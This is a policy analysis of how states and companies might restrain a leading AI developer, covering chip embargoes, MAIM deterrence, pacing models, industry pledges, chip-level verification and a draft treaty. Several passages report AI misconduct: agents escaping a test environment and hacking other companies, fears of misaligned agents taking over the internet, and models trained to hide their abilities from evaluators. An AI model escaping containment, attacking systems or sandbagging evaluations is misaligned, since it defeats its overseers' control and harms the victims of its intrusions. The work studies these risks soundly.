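Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that chip supply chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. But the leader's existing chips would keep working. If its stock had been doubling every ten months, then ten months into an embargo it would have half the chips it had planned for, but still as many as it started with. It could also keep improving its software.

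An embargo would do much more if the suppliers sent the leader's share of chips to the followers. In the October 2025 count, China and the other six G7 countries together had 29 per cent as much computing power as the United States. If the total stock, including America's, doubled every ten months and every new chip went to the followers, they would catch up in a little over six months. But they would need data centres with enough power to run the chips, and TSMC cannot lawfully make Nvidia's designs for other customers without Nvidia's consent. China has its own chip designs, and TSMC made some of them until American rules stopped it in 2020.

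Cutting off an American leader would badly hurt the suppliers, and the governments best placed to do it are among those that depend most on the United States. TSMC earns about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea and Japan host American troops. The United States could also retaliate within the supply chain, because chip factories everywhere use American machinery and design software.

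Two recent disputes give some idea of what an embargo achieves. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers use. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running by using stockpiles and new suppliers, and Japanese producers lost sales. China did better in April 2025, when it answered American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford halted a Chicago factory in May for lack of magnets. By July the United States had lifted a new ban on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal to restore rare-earth shipments. China won that concession without a coalition, but it was bargaining over trade, not asking the United States to give up its lead in AI.

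Denying inputs also encourages the target to find other sources. The Pentagon bought a stake in an American rare-earth company that summer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips, partly because of the danger to Taiwan, and TSMC already makes some in Arizona. If followers wait until the leader looks dangerous, it may no longer need their factories.

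### Export controls so far

So far, the leading state has mostly used chip denial against a follower. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added controls on machinery in 2023. Washington has since loosened some of the chip rules, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

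The controls have probably contributed to China's shortage of computing power, but how much is unclear because American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The effect on Chinese models looks smaller, since they trail American ones by only months. In 2025, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe wrote in the collection by Perry World House and RAND that the controls seemed insufficient to prevent rough parity between the two countries.

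The strongest state in the world, with the main machinery suppliers on its side, has spent four years denying chips to a rival that started with fewer of them, and the rival is still less than a year behind. A looser coalition of followers would probably achieve less against a leader with a much larger stock of chips. The best argument for trying is that computing power may matter more once AI systems do most AI research, since each additional chip would then run more AI researchers.

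New technology could also strengthen the leader's position. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose chips that report which country they are in and shut down if smuggled across a border, to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. But American companies design most of the chips, so Washington would have the most influence over who could switch them off.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The same paper contains the best-known scheme for restraining a leader by threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger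 everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. States will therefore sabotage any project that comes close, they argue, and the expectation of sabotage will deter them all from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the United States and China.

The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, running as 10,000 copies. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall than it is today, a decade of progress would take a year.

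The scheme orders the possible responses from mildest to most severe, so that a state can show growing alarm before doing anything drastic. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical attacks on the same targets. The most severe responses are wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

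For the threat to keep the peace, several things have to hold:

- Rivals can see what the leader is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, which makes spying easy. The original paper also suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a data centre's code and report only whether it broke the rules.
- Data centres stay vulnerable. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The authors want states to agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.
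- Rivals can recognise the danger point and can tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that merely runs chatbots.
- A strike does not lead to a war. Each side has to know the ladder in advance, so that it does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Data centres should be far from cities, and reckless regimes should not have large numbers of chips.

Despite its similar name, MAIM differs from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state strikes first, at a rival that may not have attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

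The historical record for such strikes is mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme. Unlike the United States and China today, neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Whether the threat would work

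Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or refuses and is hit, so it might as well try to finish. Suppose a leader values dominance at 100 and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of finishing before anybody stops it. If a strike would destroy only the programme, the leader should go ahead. Holding back becomes the better choice only if a strike would do additional harm of more than about 11 on the same scale. Followers would therefore have to threaten something besides the data centre, which means escalating further.

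Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if the leader presses on. The leader would have to spend money on protecting itself, and it might choose less alarming research methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would learn what it intended. These are good reasons to think MAIM could delay the leader, and followers who are trying to catch up may need only delay. But they also claim that a state facing such a response would not seek dominance at all, which is harder to believe of a government that thinks its rivals are about to seek it themselves.

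The danger point may also be hard to identify. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would allow earlier limits with more margin. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, for example, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example is weaker than it seems, because everybody would notice if the power grid failed, whereas AI companies are handing over their research to AI systems gradually, with full autonomy as just the last step, inside buildings that outsiders cannot enter.

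Critics and defenders also disagree about how much a follower would have to destroy. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors are picturing a single enormous project in a place that satellites can see. They are probably right that rivals could interrupt a leader that concentrates its best chips in a few sites. Mazarr has the stronger argument if the leader spreads the work over many ordinary data centres, which the threat of attack gives it a reason to do.

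Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and could start a war by mistake. Suppose a follower would lose 10 units if the leader became dominant, and 4 by carrying out a successful strike. It should strike once it thinks the leader has more than a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. With poor intelligence, one defector's story could raise its estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, which is above that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM at least gives states ways to communicate. They are right that a race would create fear even without MAIM, but a government that has prepared an attack and promised to carry it out has less time to reconsider than one that is only worried.

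*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome like the one in the joining game. A simple version of the contest partly supports this. If followers always watch and stand ready to strike, the leader gains nothing by racing and stops. The followers then have less reason to keep watching, and once they relax, the leader gains by racing again. The game does have an equilibrium, but only one in which both sides act unpredictably, with the leader sometimes racing and the followers sometimes striking.

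Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, improve its intelligence on the other, and make its data centres and infrastructure harder to disable. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that nobody gains complete dominance at any single moment. If he is right, rivals have less reason to strike. But in Fearon's bargaining model, a rival facing many small losses keeps conceding and never resists. If followers promised not to attack while the leader made its projects harder to attack, they would give up their leverage in the hope that progress stays gradual.

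### Announcing the threshold in advance

Follower states could declare in advance what would make them act. A common threshold would help with the joining problem, because each follower would know when the others were supposed to move. It would also give the leader a chance to stop before crossing it. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, notes the drawbacks. A clear red line makes a threat more credible, but it also shows the opponent how close it can safely come. Leaders also dislike tying their own hands, and American and Russian leaders have both failed to act when such lines were crossed in the past decade. If a follower did the same, its next threshold would have little credibility.

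Few followers could credibly threaten a data centre. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, suggests that a wider group could impose penalties such as tariffs, financial restrictions and trade embargoes on a state or company that broke agreed safety and security standards. He would reserve military threats, made by a coalition, for extreme cases such as AI that helps spread weapons of mass destruction. He distinguishes this approach from a preventive strike, which becomes likely partly because no such standards exist. A government could more easily justify punishing a known violation than attacking a rival on suspicion.

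An agreement between the United States and China might rest on similar threats. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that neither country would accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect cheating and stop it. In their account, fear of sabotage would first persuade the two governments to let each other inspect their data centres. Those inspections could later support a treaty, which the threat of sabotage would enforce. The threat gives each government a reason beyond goodwill to accept inspection, but a false alarm during the negotiations could provoke the attack the treaty was meant to prevent.

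### How a shift in power could cause a war early

A war could start long before the leader could dominate anyone. In Powell's model, this can happen even when everybody knows exactly how strong each side is. Rendall and his co-authors point out that nobody would know this with AI, since a government can count another country's missiles but not its AI capability. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. One of them might not realise that the other had already broken into its military networks.

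Rendall and colleagues nevertheless see reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and many politicians will dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. They think this restraint could fail if a rival's systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a smaller shift in power than an intelligence explosion would cause.

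China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If China feared falling behind, it could blockade the island to deny those chips to the United States. Export controls increase this incentive in one respect, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops.

China may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, spy on the results and try to put them to use faster than the Americans do. Attacking the pioneer would then be self-defeating. Rendall and his co-authors also find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. An openly announced American plan to sabotage Chinese data centres would presumably push it into a race faster than talk would.

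Slowing the leader can prolong the period of danger. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that states are most likely to miscalculate before AGI arrives, while they are guessing at one another's capabilities. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on openness, which a race tends to destroy, but she is right that delay has a drawback. An embargo that sets the leader back two years also leaves its rivals guessing for longer about how close it is.

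### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed follower has much less reason to fight early if its weapons would still protect it after the leader had AGI. Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, thinks they would. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy a rival's weapons in a single first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no chance to rehearse. The rival could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or deliver weapons by some means other than missiles.

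Fearon uses North Korea to show how little size matters once a state has nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than a tenth of the US population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, even against a country whose economy doubles every year.

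Rendall and his co-authors are less confident. They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit superintelligence with powers traditionally ascribed to gods, and they suggest that humans guessing at its limits may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But his argument about testing still holds under much of this uncertainty. Even if a system could design a successful first strike, its owners would have to risk their cities on an untested plan. A follower might still panic, as Mueller warns, because what governments believe about AI matters more than what it can do.

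If Fearon is right, Russia, China, Britain and France can each protect themselves from conquest by an AI leader without joining a coalition. Japan, Germany and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on American protection, which would be little help if the United States were the leader. Nuclear deterrence would also protect the leader, because bombing its data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. Its rivals would be left with embargoes and the lower half of the MAIM ladder.

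## Agreeing on a pace until others catch up

Followers need embargoes and threats only if the leader wants to keep going. A leader might slow down by choice, since a disaster caused by its own systems could destroy everything it hopes to win. Its choice depends on how likely a disaster is, how much it loses by waiting, and what its rivals do in the meantime.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

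In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and one unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year at full speed. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends on how far above the threshold that firm is, so it continues even if the firm pauses, until the threshold catches up.

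In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and a firm's only reason to slow down is to avoid the disaster.

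Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and that the yearly risk above it is a constant λ. If both keep to the speed of safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow at the full α − β, but each year they run the risk λ of losing everything. With a discount rate *r*, which measures how much less a firm values later profits, the two courses are worth this many years of present profit:

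- pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when the yearly risk λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If safety advances at half its full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.2 a year, the cut-off is 10 per cent a year.

That comparison shows which course both firms would prefer, but each firm chooses only its own speed. A firm that slows from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets back (1 − g)β because it loses fewer customers to the rival, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the firm loses 10 per cent a year if its rival also slows and 25 per cent if it doesn't.

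Below 10 per cent, racing is an equilibrium, or stable outcome, but lasting restraint is not. Between 10 and 25 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm would rather pace, but it would race against a rival that always races, because falling behind would mean giving up profit while the rival kept pushing into danger. Above 25 per cent, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

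Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader may first race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but it then stops and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they move along the threshold together. If safety is too far behind, or the lead is too valuable, the leader never stops.

The table shows how long this patience would last, using the same figures and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

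| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest that level firms wait for safety | Largest lead that a leader at the threshold gives up | Longest that firms can hide progress without restraint failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | – |
| 12% | 5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 15% | 12 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 20% | 19 months | 26 months | 55 months |
| 25% | 24 months | any | any |

At a risk of 15 per cent, a leader at the threshold lets a rival catch up if the rival is 11 months behind, but keeps racing if the rival is 12 months behind. So followers can expect a leader to hold back voluntarily when its lead is small, which is when they need it least. Firms also stop waiting for safety to catch up once it has fallen too far behind, because they lose more by waiting than they gain.

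Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, because firms give up less by keeping to its pace. At g = 0.75 the cut-offs fall to 5 and 12.5 per cent. Funding safety research therefore reduces the danger and also makes restraint a smaller sacrifice. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, both firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. In some cases two firms can also earn more by taking turns to run ahead of safety than by keeping pace with it, so the most profitable agreement need not be the safest.

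The model assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is, when in reality nobody does. It also leaves out the possibility of dominance. In the model, a firm's profits rise smoothly as it gets ahead, and no lead lets it take over its rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that hopes for a decisive advantage, or fears one, has a reason to race that the model omits. On the other hand, the model's firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and a firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down sooner.

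### Hidden progress

The last column of the table comes from a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that exceeds the agreed pace can therefore race for the length of the lag before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it. The prospect of setting off a race still deters cheating, but less as the lag grows.

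At a risk of 12 per cent, restraint holds with a lag of up to eight months, but at 11 per cent it holds only up to about four. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another leading developer, responded to calls for a slowdown by suggesting that companies were unlikely to slow their research but could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Withholding capabilities would lengthen the lag and make agreements on the pace of research harder to keep.

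Secrecy is probably more dangerous than the model implies, because in the model a system does no harm until its owner deploys it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh propose letting outside evaluators watch development inside the companies, which would shorten or remove the lag.

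### Whether restraint serves a state's own interest

Most arguments for racing treat the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this by assigning points to each outcome. Two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

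They object that these numbers leave out the dangers of racing. AGI not properly aligned with human goals could seize power, or somebody could use an obedient system to dominate the world. A rival could start a war to prevent that. Repeated shocks could wear down society until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the rest.

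Suppose the added danger takes 1.5 points from each state whenever either one races. A state that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is stable. But a state whose rival races gets 0.5 by racing and loses 1.5 by holding back, so mutual racing is stable too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to and that each state's choice influences the other's. Their argument is strong against announcing a race with a country that has not joined one, but weaker once both sides have spent heavily and neither believes the other's assurances.

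Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a loss of control must look before two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which would be ruinous for both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

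If two states are level, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence would require, then by the formulas both race when the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 9, either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the cut-offs fall to 0.8 and 6. Promising to share the gains therefore makes a pause easier to reach, provided the rival believes the promise.

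Suppose the states are unequal, so that the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy. The leader pauses once the cost exceeds about 1, but the follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader is careful and the follower is reckless, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. A leader that slows down alone may thus help the follower catch up by racing recklessly.

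The model's moratorium amounts to developing superintelligence with the greatest possible care, so a state that pauses can still win. A treaty that stopped development would also remove the chance of winning, so these cut-offs are little help in predicting when states would sign one. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit. The model requires the leaders of the two strongest AI powers to change their minds.

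### The case for keeping the lead

One can accept all these dangers and still want the leader to stay ahead. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, AGI may come soon and give its owner a decisive advantage, an authoritarian state could use this advantage to make its rule permanent, and such a state is racing or soon will be. Safety researchers may also need the most advanced models to study and to use as research assistants, in which case slowing AI would slow safety research too. And only a developer with a clear lead can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. President Trump reached the same conclusion when he rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

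Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a misaligned group of them might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught them little, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. This answers much of the worry that a slower industry would have nothing to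 study, though it is unclear how far lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones.

A delay of a year or two is harder to achieve. If its rivals keep racing, a leader can delay only by the length of its lead before they catch up. Slowing to half speed makes a six-month lead last a year, but the leader ends that year only six months behind where it would have been. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The delay could be longer if followers depend on copying the leader, since they would then slow down too.

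Amodei therefore needs either a longer American lead or China's agreement, and he is seeking both. Kumari reports that he favours tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machinery and better protection against theft, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years. These measures would give American companies more time but make an agreement harder, because the country asking China to slow down would also be trying to keep it behind. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

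### What the promises bind

Between 2018 and 2026, AI companies, their employees and governments made several statements about slowing down or helping a rival. It helps to know whom each statement binds, who would notice a breach, and what would happen next.

| | Whom it binds, and to what | Who would verify | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI, to help a careful rival that is close to AGI | Nobody outside OpenAI | No set penalty |
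| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | Nobody | – | – |
| Amodei's first step (September 2026) | Anthropic, to give outside evaluators permanent access | The evaluators | They report it |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, to internal controls and outside audits | Auditors | No legal penalty |
| American-Chinese dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments, to talk | Nobody | No set penalty |

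OpenAI's charter contains the most radical of these promises. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Such a move would be close to the opposite of balancing, because a strong follower would join the leader. It would end one race but also remove one of the few companies able to check the winner. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so it can always find a reason not to act. By 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front and had made safety its selling point, and the two companies were still competing.

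The "Pacing the Frontier" letter launched in late July 2026 with signatures from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It commits its signatories to nothing, but it shows each company that many people at its rivals share its worry. That information could matter in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where firms race only because they expect others to.

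Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic has committed only to the first. In that step, evaluators from outside organisations such as METR would work inside each company with access like an employee's, checking how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to take the same step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal authority, the evaluators would be there by invitation, and the company could ask them to leave.

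The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law. Amodei argues, in passages quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies should start on common standards voluntarily, since laws take time.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks it must either include strong verification or be so limited that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage. His options range from banning certain dangerous uses, to shared tests and a global standards body, to a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous. The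 agreements most likely to hold are therefore the ones that slow the leader least.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but none of these sets a pace for AI development. Auditors could still make it easier to check whether companies are keeping to a later agreement on pace.

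The dialogue with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping a few days earlier. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. The governments planned their next exchange for November. The channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It doesn't limit what either side builds, although a limit would have to begin with regular talks.

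In November, Amodei turned from voluntary promises to law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already begun working with. The legislation would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law could add the penalties that voluntary promises lack, at least within the United States, but it could not reassure the companies about China.

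### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked everybody to slow down, the company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Other critics warn that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

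In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the suspicion would be right if β were larger than α, which would happen if new models mostly took customers from rivals instead of bringing in new business. Both firms would then profit from a slower pace even with no danger, just as members of a cartel profit from limiting what they sell. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so that slowing down together costs both firms money. An outsider who sees two companies agree to slow down cannot tell whether they are doing it for safety or for profit.

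The terms of an agreement are a better guide to its effects than the motives behind it. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower races, so the leader makes the sacrifice and may lose its position. An agreement that slows every company equally keeps them in the same order, while one that slows the leader but denies chips to followers can widen the leader's advantage. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would wait for safety research while other measures held China back, so Chinese followers would have no chance to catch up.

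Expensive rules also burden small firms more, which could be a reason to apply them only to the largest developers. Amodei could still be right about the danger. A leading company may sincerely worry about a risk and still prefer the remedies that suit it. He acknowledged a related conflict in November, when he wrote that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

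### Verifying a limit through chips

A state that agrees to a pace needs to know that its rival is keeping to it, without revealing its own secrets to inspectors. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes building the checks into the chips themselves.

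Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record how much computing the chip does and sign the record with a secret key. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into a single statement, such as that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key and could also destroy the chip. Anyone could examine the design, since a state would not trust a secret design made by its rival.

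The processor could also enforce a rule by stopping any training run that exceeds an agreed size, or by requiring several states to approve it. It might stop the chip unless it received new instructions every three months. Whoever wrote those instructions would have great power over everyone's AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could hold this power jointly, but the group would need a voting rule that neither the leader nor its rivals could exploit.

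Such a record would greatly shorten Fudenberg and Koh's lag, because rivals would learn of a large training run long before anyone released the model. But counting operations is much easier than measuring what a model can do. A developer could train its model to hide its abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call testing such a model a very difficult open problem. They are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. The device would have to withstand a government with years to attack it. It also couldn't record operations on chips that lack it, so an agreement would have to deal with all those already in use.

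### A draft agreement between the United States and China

The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues contains the full text of an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful states could join. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough to rule out Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that nearly matched GPT-5, because training it took almost six times the permitted number of operations.

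Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would visit the facilities in person until devices like the guarantee processor were ready.

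Limits on computing alone would soon fail, because better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this number falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, work that would take the 16 chips four years today would take them under three weeks four years from now. The agreement therefore also bans research that advances general AI or weakens verification. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, informants and spying. Because a new idea can fit in a notebook, the research ban is probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, and it is also the most intrusive.

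States would respond to a breach first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the offender's AI projects. Disrupting them would carry the dangers of sabotage between nuclear powers. It might also come too late, because a state that left the agreement would still have its chips and could quickly resume large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but it also makes it easier to break.

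They acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits, leaked secrets and new powers that governments could abuse. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They admit that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025, and propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures. A deal between the two countries alone would probably hold for only a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so others would have to join.

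A halt might preserve much of the American lead for as long as the agreement lasted, although Scher and colleagues count the loss of that lead as a drawback of their plan. The United States could keep using its existing models, while no follower could lawfully carry out training runs as large as the ones that produced them. China could ask for access to American models as a condition of signing, and guarantee processors could make that possible. The United States could supply a model that China could run privately on its own chips but not copy or alter, and that the United States could not withdraw.

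## How catching up changes the risk of disaster

An agreement that freezes everyone's progress leaves the leader in front, so followers who fear the leader have a reason to refuse it and try to catch up instead. If they succeed, several developers will be nearly level just as AI becomes most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to leave less time for AI safety work, draw people and money away from it, and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on it. They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

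### A race in which safety costs speed

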